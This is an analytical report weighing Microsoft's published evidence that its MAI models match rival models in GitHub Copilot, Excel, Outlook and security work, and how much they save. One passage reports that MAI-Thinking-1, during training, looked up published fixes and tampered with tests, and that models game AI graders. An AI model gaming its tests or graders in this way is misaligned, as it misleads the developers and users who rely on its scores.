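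Small models do best on narrow tasks. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) tested models on relation extraction, the task of identifying how the people, places and things in a text are connected. Across seven benchmarks, a model with 3 billion parameters tuned for the task averaged 0.844 out of 1, and a tuned model with half a billion averaged 0.828. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with no training for the task, scored 0.693 and 0.662. The tuned models also had two worked examples in each prompt, but the best tuned model without examples still scored 0.821.

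Some of this advantage may come from learning the test's conventions. In *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026), models had to sort documents into 51 fixed subcategories, and GPT-5 sometimes made up its own. The tuned model led the frontier models by 15–20 percentage points on the main benchmark but by only 7.4 on real documents. Learning the conventions can still help a company, since software may reject an answer in the wrong format, but it doesn't mean that the small model understands the documents better.

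Whether a small model matches a larger one also depends on which larger model it is compared with. *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026) compared models at detecting anxiety in social media posts. A tuned model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.812, just above GPT-5.6 Luna at 0.806 and below Claude Sonnet 5 at 0.846. *Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling* (2025) calls a large model's extra parameters a liability in tool use, but the baselines its small model beat were old ChatGPT and Claude setups.

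### Where specialisation should fail

Microsoft claims parity in Excel only for "the most common tasks". A specialised model is most likely to fall short on rare tasks, because its training included few of them. Chi and colleagues also tested their model on professional work that wasn't in its training data. Its success rate on beginners' finance tasks rose from 15.6% to 29.3%, but in real estate it stayed at 1.1%, or one task in 89.

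A model can also apply a familiar method where it doesn't fit. Microsoft AI gave MAI-Code-1-Flash 186 trick questions, including well-known puzzles with a crucial detail reversed. It scored 85.8% overall, but less than 50% in some of the categories where the usual solution leads to a wrong answer.

Errors accumulate on long tasks. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time and can't repair its mistakes, it will finish a 20-step task about 67% of the time, but a 50-step task only about 36% of the time. Microsoft doesn't rely on its small models for the hardest work. Xu (2026), in *MAI-Code-1-Flash*, promises larger MAI models for more complex coding. Microsoft's security system sends the hardest 10% of tasks to GPT-5.4, according to Suleyman (2026) in *Optimizing the frontier performance curve*.

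Training can help with long tasks, though. Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 coding tasks. This training raised the number of software projects it completed from 1 to 5 out of 20, in a test with time limits of up to ten hours. None of the training tasks had been that long. The model still failed at 15 projects, and it is about seven times the size of MAI-Code-1-Flash.

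A change of tools could also hurt a model that has trained in only one harness. Microsoft ran all its evals of MAI-Code-1-Flash in the GitHub Copilot harness, so the scores don't measure how well the model would work elsewhere. But the Kimi model improved in two harnesses it had never trained in. In one, it scored 82.0% on command-line tasks, against a published 67.4% for the untrained version. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) also reports that a model trained in a simulated customer-support company gained between 4.5% and 7.4% on outside tests of tool use.

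These results suggest that some of what a model learns carries over to new tools. But both studies, like the one on office work, come from Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers. They also used models much larger than MAI-Code-1-Flash, and larger models may have more capacity to learn general habits alongside the details of one product.

Graders are a more basic weakness, because a model learns whatever earns a high score. While training MAI-Thinking-1 on coding tasks, Microsoft caught it looking up the published fix online, searching for it in the project's history, and tampering with the tests. Microsoft restricted internet access, removed the later history, and restored the test files before grading. Microsoft acknowledges that this doesn't prevent all cheating, such as altering the testing software.

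In a spreadsheet, cheating could look like attempt D in the invented example. Chi and colleagues' grader compares the calculated values in the answer cells, so a typed number can earn full marks, and damage elsewhere in the workbook can go unnoticed. For its 2025 Excel agent, Microsoft also used AI graders, which judged whether a user could verify the result and whether it felt native to Excel. An AI grader might well penalize typed-in totals, but Microsoft found while training MAI-Thinking-1 that models game such judgments more easily than fixed rules. If the product's evals miss the same problems as the grader, scores will keep rising while the spreadsheets get worse.

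## Do the reported results show that MAI models match or beat other companies' models?

The reported results only partly show that MAI models match or beat other companies' models. In GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's data suggest that MAI-Code-1-Flash did somewhat better than two other small models, but a larger model from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family did slightly better still. Microsoft claimed parity with GPT-5.6 in Excel without publishing any scores, and it gave no quality figures for Outlook. Independent tests are scarce, so the answer depends heavily on how Microsoft made its comparisons.

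### What "10% higher" means in GitHub Copilot

On 23 July, Microsoft AI said that in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, MAI-Code-1-Flash had a code acceptance rate about 10% higher than that of GPT-5.4 Mini or Claude Haiku 4.5. Its median token use was 10% lower than theirs, according to the company, and programmers were 6% more likely to come back than with GPT-5.4 Mini and 11% more likely than with Haiku.

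Six days later Xu published the details, which come from two separate sets of data. The acceptance figures cover people who chose their own model in VS Code's chat between 2 June and 24 July. Each number is relative to MAI-Code-1-Flash:

| Model | Suggestions accepted | Code kept after 10 minutes of editing | Code kept at commit | Tokens per turn | Turns per commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −10% | −2% | −8% | −10% | +28% |
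| GPT-5.4 Mini | −7% | −3% | −8% | +7% | +17% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +4% | +3% | +3% | +67% | +17% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | −6% | +4% | +6% | +94% | +11% |

A turn is one request and its reply. A commit is the moment a programmer saves a set of changes to the project's history.

The 10% is almost certainly a relative difference, not a gap of 10 percentage points. If programmers accepted 40% of the MAI model's suggestions, a relative gap of 10% would mean that they accepted 36% of Haiku's, while a gap of 10 points would mean 30%. Xu uses the same notation for token counts, where a percentage difference can only be relative. Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 1.1 Flash* (2026), about the model's successor, also uses a relative figure. It reports a "22% improvement" on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1, while the scores in Microsoft AI's model card rose 11 points, from 51.7% to 62.9%. Microsoft hasn't published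 the acceptance rates, so outsiders can't calculate the gap in points.

"About 10%" also rounds two different leads to one number. The table implies that the MAI model's acceptance rate was 11% higher than Haiku's but only 7.5% higher than GPT-5.4 Mini's. In his 29 July post, Suleyman gave 10% for both, without "approximately".

An acceptance rate measures how often programmers keep a model's suggestions. It is a useful signal because people tend to reject obviously wrong code, but it doesn't measure whether the code works. A programmer can accept a suggestion and delete it a minute later, or accept a bug that nobody notices for months. Small edits are probably easier to accept than ambitious ones, so a model could raise its rate by suggesting simpler changes. Kimi K2.7 Code had a lower acceptance rate than the MAI model, but more of its code survived to the commit.

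Survival at commit is arguably a better measure than acceptance, and MAI-Code-1-Flash led both small models on it too, so the basic claim doesn't depend on acceptance alone. However, GPT-5.6 Luna beat the MAI model on all three quality measures, while using many more tokens.

A bigger problem with this data is that people probably chose different models for different jobs. Somebody might pick a small, cheap model to rename a variable and save a larger one for a difficult bug. The larger model would then get harder tasks, and its lead in the table would understate how much better it is. Task difficulty could also differ among the small models, though there is less reason to expect it.

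### The experiment with random assignment

Xu tried to address this problem with A/B tests in Auto, the VS Code setting that chooses a model for the user. Different groups of users got different models. This is the right design, because with enough users the groups should bring similar tasks.

For this experiment, Xu reported only how much people used the models and whether they returned, not how much code they accepted or kept. The return figures of 6% and 11% come from this experiment, but Microsoft's main quality claim for GitHub Copilot, the 10% acceptance figure, still relies on data from people who chose their own model.

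Return visits are weaker evidence of quality, since people might come back because a model is fast. The size of the effect is also hard to judge. Over two days, repeat use was 11% lower with Haiku than with the MAI model, but over four days it was 37% lower. The wider gap might reflect a real and growing preference, or the estimates might be unstable because there were too few users. Xu gave no sample sizes or error bars for either set of data.

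Microsoft AI had made the smaller claim on 23 July that users took more turns with MAI-Code-1-Flash than with GPT-5.4 Mini and Haiku. Xu ran a significance test and found that the difference from GPT-5.4 Mini was not statistically significant.

The token claim needs some untangling too. Among people who chose their own model, Haiku used 10% *fewer* tokens per turn than MAI-Code-1-Flash. In the A/B test, Haiku used 11% more tokens in total, although its users took 5% fewer turns. That works out at roughly 17% more tokens per turn, the opposite of the first result. (It's only a rough calculation, as Xu reported medians, which don't divide neatly.)

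The two groups of users may have given Haiku different work, or "total tokens", which Xu doesn't define, may include text the model reads as well as text it writes. The A/B figure is the better one for Nadella's purposes, and it supports a saving of about 10%. Haiku's users also needed 28% more turns to reach a commit in the first set of data, so short replies didn't necessarily make it economical.

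### How strong were the competitors?

GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 are both small models, but GPT-5.4 Mini was the stronger one to compare against. MEO Advisors' *AA Coding Index* (2026), which copies coding scores from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, lists GPT-5.4 Mini at 51.5 in early June. That was behind the leader, GPT-5.5, at 59.1, but ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-sized Anthropic model, at 46.4. Haiku 4.5 dated from October 2025, and some programmers complained on launch day that it was too easy to beat.

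In June, Haiku was the only competitor in Microsoft AI's model card for MAI-Code-1-Flash. The card for its successor in August added GPT-5.4 Mini and tested Haiku again, with noticeably different results:

| Test | MAI-Code-1-Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified, June card | 71.6% | 66.6% | Not included |
| SWE-Bench Verified, August card | 71.6% | 69.8% | 69.2% |
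| Terminal-Bench 2, June card | 54.8% | 41.6% | Not included |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, August card | 51.7% | 49.4% | 60.7% |

The MAI model's lead over Haiku on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software fixes, shrank from 5 points to 1.8. A 1.8-point lead amounts to nine tasks, which could easily be due to chance. Anthropic reports a score of 73.3% for Haiku on this benchmark, which would put Haiku ahead. On Terminal-Bench, where models work through a command line, the MAI model's lead shrank from 13 points to about 2, perhaps partly because the second test used a newer version of the benchmark. GPT-5.4 Mini beat the MAI model there by 9 points.

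Microsoft AI's June launch post also advertised "up to 60% fewer tokens" than Haiku on SWE-Bench Verified. Haiku averaged 27,300 tokens per task then but 20,900 in August, which reduces the saving to 48%. The August card doesn't include the launch post's largest lead on a coding benchmark, 16 points over Haiku on the harder SWE-Bench Pro.

These tests also favored MAI-Code-1-Flash because Microsoft had trained it in the GitHub Copilot harness. That is fair for Nadella's argument, since he was talking about Microsoft's products, and GitHub Copilot users get the model and the harness together. But the harness may not suit every competitor. In one of Microsoft's internal tests in August, Haiku built 11.5% of web apps correctly from a written description, while GPT-5.4 Mini built 58.3%. The two models scored almost the same on SWE-Bench Verified, so the gap may have more to do with the setup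 than with ability.

MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, released on 11 August, scored 62.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, narrowly passing GPT-5.4 Mini. Microsoft AI also reported that 4% more of its code survived than its predecessor's and that return visits rose by 9%. A 4% gain would be about enough to match GPT-5.6 Luna in Xu's table, but Microsoft didn't publish that comparison. According to the Polish technology site CentrumXP (2026), Microsoft planned to withdraw MAI-Code-1-Flash, the model covered by the July results, from GitHub Copilot on 10 September.

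### Excel: parity with which GPT-5.6, and on what?

Microsoft published its conclusion about Excel without the supporting data. Microsoft AI wrote on 23 July that "user feedback from production traffic" put its model on par with GPT-5.6 for the most common tasks. On the earnings call, Nadella called the quality "comparable", according to Microsoft's transcript. Neither said whether the feedback came from a thumbs-up button, a survey or something else, or how many people gave it. Microsoft also hasn't listed the common tasks or given their share of all requests.

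GPT-5.6 is a family of models, and it isn't clear which one Microsoft meant. Willison (2026) noted in August that one of them, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 52 on Artificial Analysis' general index at its highest setting, the same as a new open-weight model with only 27 billion parameters. Matching Luna would be a smaller achievement than matching a stronger GPT-5.6 model.

The way Microsoft routes requests could also distort the comparison. Suppose that GPT-5.6 satisfies 90% of users on simple requests and 70% on hard ones, while the MAI model satisfies 85% on simple ones and fewer than 70% on hard ones. If Microsoft sends the MAI model only simple requests and sends GPT-5.6 an equal number of each, GPT-5.6 will average 80% and look worse, although it is better on both kinds. The words "for the most common tasks" suggest that Microsoft compared the two on similar requests. A convincing test would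 also assign each of those requests to one of the models at random.

The comparison would also need a lot of ratings. With 200 for each model and about 80% of them positive, the margin of error on the difference is around 8 percentage points, so Microsoft could fail to detect a difference even if its model were clearly worse. Narrowing the margin to 1 point takes about 12,000 ratings per model, which shouldn't be hard to collect in Excel. Microsoft may have collected that many, but "on par" means little unless we know how many ratings it is based on.

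User ratings can also miss errors in spreadsheets, because somebody who asks for a total and gets a plausible number will probably be satisfied even if the formula left out a row. Software or an expert therefore needs to check the finished workbook as well.

At the Build keynote in June, Suleyman said that an MAI model tuned for Excel was "comparable to GPT 5.4 on public and private benchmarks", according to Microsoft AI's transcript. He didn't name the benchmarks or give a score. Seven weeks later, Microsoft compared the model with GPT-5.6, but based the comparison on user feedback instead of benchmarks, so the two claims don't show that the model improved.

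Another explanation is that ordinary Excel users can't tell GPT-5.4 from GPT-5.6 on common tasks. This would fit Nadella's argument in his essay that some capabilities are saturated. Microsoft's claim could then be true, and its model a sensible choice for those tasks, even if GPT-5.6 were much better at difficult ones.

Less common tasks presumably go to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, since Nadella wrote that Microsoft would keep using these for "frontier needs". Microsoft hasn't explained how Excel classifies requests as common or less common. If a hard request is misclassified as common, the user gets the small model's answer.

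Outsiders can't easily check these results. Office Watch, a site for users of Microsoft Office, showed Excel's model menu with "Auto" as the default and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 as the alternatives. Users couldn't select the MAI model and test it on the same workbook as the others. The secrecy helps Microsoft's own comparison in one way, because people who don't know which model they are using can't mark it down for its name. But Office Watch argued that paying customers are entitled to know, and said the quality of the MAI models "remains to be proved in the real world".

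### Outlook: no figures

In his essay, Nadella counted Outlook among the early successes, while Microsoft AI still listed it as work in progress. Neither gave a measure of quality or named a competing model. Office Watch relayed a report that MAI models were already working in both Outlook and Excel, and said Microsoft had declined to comment.

Microsoft hasn't published a result for Outlook that can be assessed. It could produce a useful one without much difficulty by assigning models at random and measuring how often people send a drafted reply without rewriting it, or by checking whether summaries of long email threads leave out deadlines.

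In November Microsoft introduced MAI Work Flash, a model for its Microsoft 365 products. According to TrustList's *MAI Code 2 Flash* (2026), a business directory entry, the model is a further optimised version of a coding model and has no page of its own. Its quality in Outlook is therefore just as unclear.

### Outperforming frontier models "in many use-cases"

None of the results for these three products supports Nadella's boldest claim, that MAI models outperform general-purpose frontier models in many uses. Support would have to come from elsewhere, such as the security system he described on the call, in which an MAI model works alongside a frontier model.

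The closest match is a result from the June keynote, where Suleyman said that Microsoft had tuned its models for tasks from the consulting firm McKinsey. He said the tuned models had the highest win rate (the share of head-to-head comparisons a model wins) and outperformed GPT-5.5 on quality. This is the right kind of comparison, because GPT-5.5 was a frontier model at the time. But Suleyman didn't give the win rate or the number of tasks, or say who judged them. The result also depends on how much effort went into the instructions and examples for GPT-5.5, because those can improve a general model's performance without any training.

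Suleyman also said in the keynote that human raters who didn't know which model was which preferred MAI-Thinking-1, the flagship, to Claude Sonnet 4.6, but he didn't say by how much. On SWE-Bench Pro it scored 52.8%, which he described as "right alongside" Claude Opus 4.6. Pritchard (2026), in *Microsoft MAI vs Claude*, pointed out that Opus 4.6 was ahead on three other benchmarks, covering graduate-level science, command-line work and software fixes, and that the MAI model led only on the mathematics competition AIME 2025. Opus 4.6 was also no longer Anthropic's best model. Artificial Analysis had already ranked Opus 4.7 and 4.8 by the week of the keynote.

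The SWE-Bench Pro score is also puzzling because MAI-Code-1-Flash scored 51.2% on the same benchmark with about a seventh of the parameters. Perhaps the small model is nearly as good at coding as the flagship, or perhaps its specialised training and familiar harness raised its score. Either way, a score near Opus 4.6's on this test is not good evidence that a model is near Opus 4.6 in general.

Customers' reports are mostly testimonials that Microsoft chose. Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 2 and Flash*, a product page for the November coding models, quotes a company that develops automated-driving software. After training on the company's past fixes, MAI Code 2 Flash produced ready-to-merge fixes in 44% of the cases where frontier models' fixes had needed human rework. The test included only cases that the frontier models had got wrong, and even a worse model would solve some of those. To know which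 is better overall, we would also need to know how often the tuned model failed where the frontier models had succeeded.

### MAI Code 2 and the newer competition

MAI Code 2, which Microsoft released on 17 November, is the first MAI coding model that the company compares directly with large frontier models. Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 2 and Code 2 Flash* (2026) presents it as a model for common enterprise coding tasks. The product page credits it with 96% of the performance of Claude Opus 5.5. Aleinikov (2026), in *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review*, broke that figure down into Microsoft's scores on four benchmarks:

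| Benchmark | MAI Code 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 73.2% | 69.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.6% | 78.7% |
| SWE-Atlas | 43.1% | 57.5% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 52.0% | 56.0% |
| Average | 63.2% | 65.3% |

These results are much better than any Microsoft had in July. An MAI model beats a leading general-purpose model on two public benchmarks, so "match or beat" fairly describes part of the table. But the 96% compares average scores, and doesn't mean that MAI Code 2 can do 96% of what Opus 5.5 can. On SWE-Atlas, its score is only 75% of Opus 5.5's. Aleinikov considers that benchmark a test of complex work across a whole codebase and concludes that MAI Code 2 can't simply replace Opus 5.5 for such work, but GitHub (2026) recommends MAI Code 2 for "repository-wide reasoning".

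The smaller MAI Code 2 Flash averaged 61.0% on three of these benchmarks, compared with 55.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and 53.9% for Claude Haiku 5.5, according to a Chinese news report on the launch (吴, 2026, *微软编程 AI 模型*). As in July, Microsoft's clearest lead is over other small models.

Microsoft ran the benchmarks in its own command-line version of GitHub Copilot, without subagents (helper agents that take on parts of a task). TrustList's *MAI Code 2* (2026) notes this, along with Microsoft's statement that the models aren't yet tuned for very long agent tasks or basic science. The product page also claims that 64% of users preferred MAI Code 2's interface designs to those of GPT-6.1 Sol. According to TrustList, the figure comes from a blind comparison in which 258 annotators preferred the MAI model's designs 64% of the time. With that many people, the preference is unlikely to be due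 to chance, but it applies to the look of web interfaces and not to coding in general.

TrustList found no independent test of MAI Code 2, and Aleinikov noted two days after the launch that Artificial Analysis hadn't listed it yet. A listing there would settle several open questions. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* describes a coding index that has three parts, with 132, 66 and 124 tasks, and averages three attempts at each task to reduce the role of luck. The index uses newer versions of two of Microsoft's four benchmarks, FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench 4.1. Terminal-Bench 4.1 could separate the models better than version 2.1, on which MAI Code 2 already scores almost 85%.

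Microsoft's comparisons also go out of date quickly. GitHub launched MAI Code 2 with a comparison to GPT-6.1 Sol and, on the same day, added GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra to Copilot. GPT-5.6, the standard of comparison for Excel in July, was by then a generation old. Matching it no longer means matching the best model OpenAI offers, although an Excel model that handled common tasks well in July will still do so, and a newer GPT may add little for people who use it for those tasks.

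## How much do the MAI models save, and where does the saving come from?

Microsoft's reported savings range from 10% to 89%, but the figures measure different things, and the largest are best cases for voice and image models. Microsoft has published much less about the language models that do most of a Copilot's work. It reports about 10% fewer tokens in GitHub Copilot and "significantly lower cost" in Excel, but gives no figure for Excel.

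Most of the large figures are for GPU cost, the cost of the chip time used to run a model. They exclude the cost of training the model, paying the people who build it, and running the rest of the product. If GPU time makes up half of what a feature costs to run, an 84% saving on GPUs cuts the feature's running cost by 42%. Suleyman wrote on 29 July that MAI models were "in many cases saving 50-90% of GPU costs", but he gave GPU percentages for only two products.

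### Where the savings come from

The cost of running a model on a task is roughly three numbers multiplied together:

cost per task = tokens used × computing per token × price of that computing

Suppose a new model uses 10% fewer tokens, needs half as much computing per token, and runs on chips that cost 20% less for the same computing. The task then costs 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36 of what it did before, a saving of 64%. Microsoft has worked on all three and also tries to send only hard tasks to expensive models. It hasn't published a breakdown for any product, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

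The token saving looks like the smallest part of the overall saving. Microsoft's 10% figure for GitHub Copilot is also a difference in medians, which can be a poor guide to the total bill. If nine jobs use 10,000 tokens each and a tenth job uses 500,000, the median is 10,000, but the long job uses 85% of the tokens. Cutting the nine short jobs by 10% would lower the median by 10% but the total by only 1.5%.

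A smaller model could save much more. As a rule of thumb, a language model does about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token. MAI-Code-1-Flash has 5 billion active parameters, so it needs about 10 billion operations per token, while Microsoft's flagship, MAI-Thinking-1, needs about 70 billion. Microsoft hasn't given a similar comparison with GPT-5.6, the model it used as the standard in Excel.

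Size also determines which chips can run a model. Microsoft AI says its Excel model can run on Nvidia's A100 and H100, which date from 2020 and 2022, and that this "significantly lowers the cost of deployment". The model's 137 billion total parameters take up 137 gigabytes at one byte each, which would fit on two chips with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece. A model with a trillion parameters would need at least 13 such chips.

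Using old chips still costs Microsoft money, even though it bought them years ago. They are slower and use more electricity for the same work. Amy Hood also said on the July call that customers wanted more computing than Microsoft could supply, so an A100 used for Excel may be one that Microsoft could have rented out. The gain probably comes from freeing newer chips for large models that run badly on old ones. Microsoft hasn't said how large that gain is.

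Nadella also said that MAI models get 40% more performance per watt on Microsoft's own Maia 200 chip, but he gave no baseline. A gain of that size would reduce the electricity needed for the same work by about 29%, but electricity is only part of the cost of a chip.

Nadella said the Maia 200 chip delivers 30% better performance per dollar than the newest hardware in Microsoft's data centres, which would make the same work cost about 23% less. But Maia 200 also runs OpenAI's models, so Microsoft could get some of this saving without building any models of its own. In October, Nadella raised the electricity figure to "up to 1.7 times more tokens per watt" for AI features in Teams and Copilot, according to *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Again he named no baseline, and he didn't say which models were running.

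### The image and voice results

Microsoft AI's post of 23 July on its new image and voice models contains most of the product figures:

| Product | Model | Reported result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics 365 Contact Center | MAI-Voice-2-Flash | Up to 89% lower GPU cost | None given |
| PowerPoint, editing images | MAI-Image-2.5 | Up to 84% lower GPU cost | GPT-Image-2 |
| OneDrive, editing images | MAI-Image-2.5 | 2.5 times the efficiency, 26% higher save rate, about 25% lower P95 latency | Apparently the period before the rollout |
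| Dragon Copilot, medical transcription | MAI-Transcribe-1.5 | 50% fewer errors in most languages | The previous model, unnamed |

The PowerPoint figure is the easiest to interpret because it compares an MAI model with a named competitor, GPT-Image-2, but there is some doubt about which MAI model was used. Microsoft AI and Nadella both credited MAI-Image-2.5, while Suleyman credited MAI-Image-2.5-Flash, the version for high volumes. If it was Flash, Microsoft was comparing its economy model with GPT-Image-2, and we would want to know whether the pictures were as good.

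"Up to 84%" means that at least one case reached 84%, so the average saving could be close to 84% or far below it. For example, if all of PowerPoint's image edits used to cost the same, and a tenth of them now saved 84% while the rest saved 30%, the average saving would be about 35% and "up to 84%" would still be accurate.

For voice, Nadella dropped the "up to" on the earnings call and cited an "89% reduction of GPU costs". He gave no baseline, so the figure is very hard to use. An 89% saving means the new model needs about a ninth of the chip time. Microsoft AI says MAI-Voice-2-Flash is twice as fast as MAI-Voice-2 and 32% cheaper to buy, which is a much smaller gap. Nadella was therefore probably comparing the new model with an older or third-party voice model, though that is a guess.

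Microsoft also switches between efficiency gains and cost savings, whose percentages aren't directly comparable. On Microsoft's April call, Nadella reported a gain of up to 260% in GPU efficiency for MAI-Image-2. That means up to 3.6 times the output for the same chip time, or a cost saving of up to 72%. July's 84% saving in PowerPoint is equivalent to an efficiency gain of 525%, so it is the larger improvement if the two baselines were similar.

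The OneDrive results are more informative because they cover quality and speed as well as efficiency. The save rate is presumably the share of edited images that people keep. P95 latency is the time within which 95% of requests finish, so a 25% cut means slow edits became noticeably quicker. These results are all "since rollout", which suggests a before-and-after comparison. If OneDrive changed its editing screen in the same weeks, that could also have affected the save rate.

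Microsoft AI said the efficiency figure applied "under medium-utilization production workloads". Utilisation is how busy the chips are. A chip costs about the same whether it is processing one image or many, so a model's cost per image depends on the load. Six days later Suleyman left out this condition and described the gain as "up to 2.5x greater token efficiency". That sounds as if the model used fewer tokens, which Microsoft AI hadn't said in the first post.

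The OneDrive figures also help illustrate Nadella's cost-to-outcome measure. If 2.5 times the efficiency means each edit takes 40% of the previous chip time, and the share of edits that people save rises by 26%, then the cost per saved image falls to 0.40 ÷ 1.26, or about 32% of what it was. Better quality therefore increases the saving from 60% per edit to 68% per saved image. If people instead saved a smaller share of a cheaper model's edits, the saving per saved image would be smaller than the saving per edit.

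Dragon Copilot, which writes up doctors' conversations with patients, has a quality result but no cost figure. The 50% reduction in errors comes from Microsoft's internal tests on multilingual recordings. In October, Nadella called MAI-Transcribe the most accurate and cheapest transcription model in the world, but gave no prices or error rates.

### Security: half the cost of what?

Microsoft's security system, code-named MDASH, is the company's clearest example of dividing work between a cheap model and an expensive one. It looks for flaws in software, checks which are real and helps to fix them. Microsoft AI's *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Model Card* (2026) describes the cheap model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, as a version of MAI-Code-1-Flash that Microsoft trained further for this work. The expensive model is GPT-5.4.

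Microsoft has given several figures for the split. Suleyman wrote that the small model handles "up to 90%" of tasks. David Weston, who runs AI security at Microsoft, put its share of the work at roughly 95%, according to Axios' *Microsoft unveils new cyber model, agentic security tools to fight hackers* (2026). According to the model card, Microsoft replaced 80% of the models in the system. These figures could all be true, since they measure different things (tasks, work and models).

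With both models, MDASH scored 95.95% on CyberGym, a benchmark with more than 1,500 tasks based on real software flaws. Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber each scored around 83%. But MDASH had reached 88.4% using only OpenAI's models, before it got the MAI model. So over a third of its lead over Mythos came from Microsoft's harness and OpenAI's models. MAI-Cyber-1-Flash helped raise the score by another 7.5 points, a good result for such a cheap model.

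The size of the lead also depends on the scoring rule. In a 13 August clarification to *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH*, Suleyman and Gallot (2026) explained that the 96% counts any input that crashes the software. MDASH scores 90.4% if one of its attempts has to match a flaw on the benchmark's list, and 86.3% if it has to pick a single final answer. They don't say which rule produced the competitors' scores. If it was the strictest, the lead over Mythos shrinks from about 12 points to 2 or 3.

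The bigger problem with the cost claim is that Microsoft's published comparison is with its own older system, not with Mythos. Nadella said on the July call that the combination beat Mythos "at half the cost", and Suleyman wrote much the same that day. But Suleyman and Gallot say the 50% saving is relative to Microsoft's best previous version of MDASH, which used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.3 Codex. They give no cost for Mythos, though MDASH may well be cheaper.

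### The routing arithmetic

As a simplified example, suppose that 100 tasks used to cost $1 each, and that the 10 hard ones still do. To cut the total bill from $100 to $50, the small model has to do the 90 easy tasks for $40, or about 44 cents each.

Hard tasks usually cost more than average, though, because a model works on them for longer. That makes the target more difficult to reach:

| Old cost of a hard task, compared with the average | Hard tasks' share of the old bill | What an easy task can cost, as a share of its old cost |
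|---|---|---|
| The same | 10% | 44% |
| Twice | 20% | 38% |
| Three times | 30% | 29% |
| Four times | 40% | 17% |
| Five times | 50% | 0% |

In the last row, the hard tasks use up the whole $50, so the small model would have to cost nothing. Sending 90% of tasks to a cheap model may save very little if the other 10% account for most of the spending.

The calculation also assumes that the system recognises a hard task in advance. If the small model tries every task first and passes on the ones it fails, Microsoft pays twice for the ten hard tasks. In the simplest case, where hard tasks cost the same as the others, the small model then has to cost 40 cents per task instead of 44.

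A model with 5 billion active parameters should do an easy task for much less than 44% of a large model's cost. If it cost only a tenth as much, and hard tasks cost the same as the others, the bill would fall to $19. Microsoft reports a saving of only half, so perhaps the hard tasks made up nearly half of the old bill, or the small model uses many more tokens. The old system also included GPT-5.4 Mini, so some of the easy work was presumably cheap already.

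A later figure suggests a smaller saving. In October, Nadella said that MAI-Cyber was powering over 40% of the scans in Microsoft's code scanner, presumably MDASH, "at 18% lower cost per scan". If the 18% applies only to the scans that use MAI-Cyber, the saving in practice is far below the 50% claimed in July. If it is an average across all scans, each MAI-Cyber scan saves about 45%, which is close to the July claim. Nadella's wording fits the first reading better.

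Routing can also save money without any MAI models. Copilot Fusion, which became widely available in October, combines several models for programming work, and Nadella said it gives frontier-level quality at up to 77% lower cost. He attributed the saving to the wide differences in price among frontier models and said customers should want Anthropic and OpenAI to compete for every task. Anyone who chooses carefully among other companies' models might therefore get some of the savings that Microsoft gets from MAI models.

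### What reaches Microsoft's accounts

On the July call, Hood said model diversification could improve margins in the future. She mentioned it alongside cheaper chips and other efficiency work, and gave no figure for savings so far.

Cloud gross margin, the share of cloud revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, shows no obvious benefit. It was 71% in July to September 2024 (Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q1*) and had fallen to 65% by April to June 2026 (Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q4*). It rose to 66% in the next quarter, but Hood expected roughly 65% for the one after that. Her main explanation was that lower-margin Azure was becoming a larger part of the business.

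The savings may still be real. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results put quarterly cloud revenue at $63.9 billion, so savings would have to reach about $640 million a quarter to raise the margin by one percentage point. Cheaper speech in one call-centre product is unlikely to save that much. The margin might also have been a little lower without the MAI models, but we can't tell from the accounts.

GitHub Copilot shows how hard it is to separate the causes of a saving. In one earlier quarter, Microsoft named the growing use of GitHub Copilot as one of two reasons for a 47% rise in the cost of revenue in the business segment that includes Azure. The product's margins then improved between April and June 2026. MAI-Code-1-Flash was added to it on 2 June, but GitHub also began charging by use that month. Hood credited the new pricing for the improvement and didn't mention the model.

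A saving on chips can also lead to extra sales instead of lower costs. Hood said in October that greater efficiency had let Microsoft give more GPU capacity to Foundry customers, who were waiting for it. Much of that efficiency has little to do with MAI. In July, Nadella said that Microsoft had quadrupled the throughput of Copilot workloads (the amount of work its computers do) since the start of the year, and he attributed this to chips, systems and software. In October he reported another 50% increase and added models to the list of causes.

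Some of the cost also moves to another part of the accounts. Running a model for customers counts towards the cost of revenue and so lowers gross margin, but developing one counts as research and development, which doesn't affect gross margin. An MAI model could therefore improve the gross margin of a Copilot even if Microsoft took years to recover the cost of training it. Hood said in July that operating expenses had risen 10%, partly because of computing, staff and data for research and development. Nadella said in October that the aim was to match leading models within three to six months "at a fraction of the training cost", but he didn't say how much Microsoft was spending.

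### What reaches customers

When a customer pays a flat monthly price per user, Microsoft keeps any saving unless it lowers the price or offers more for the same money. Microsoft has been moving away from flat prices alone. GitHub Copilot introduced usage-based billing in June, and Cowork, an agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot for longer tasks, followed in July. From 1 December, Microsoft was due to switch on usage-based billing by default for eligible services under Copilot Business, its licence for smaller firms. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reported a default limit of 4,000 credits per user per month, which resellers managing these licences can change or set to zero.

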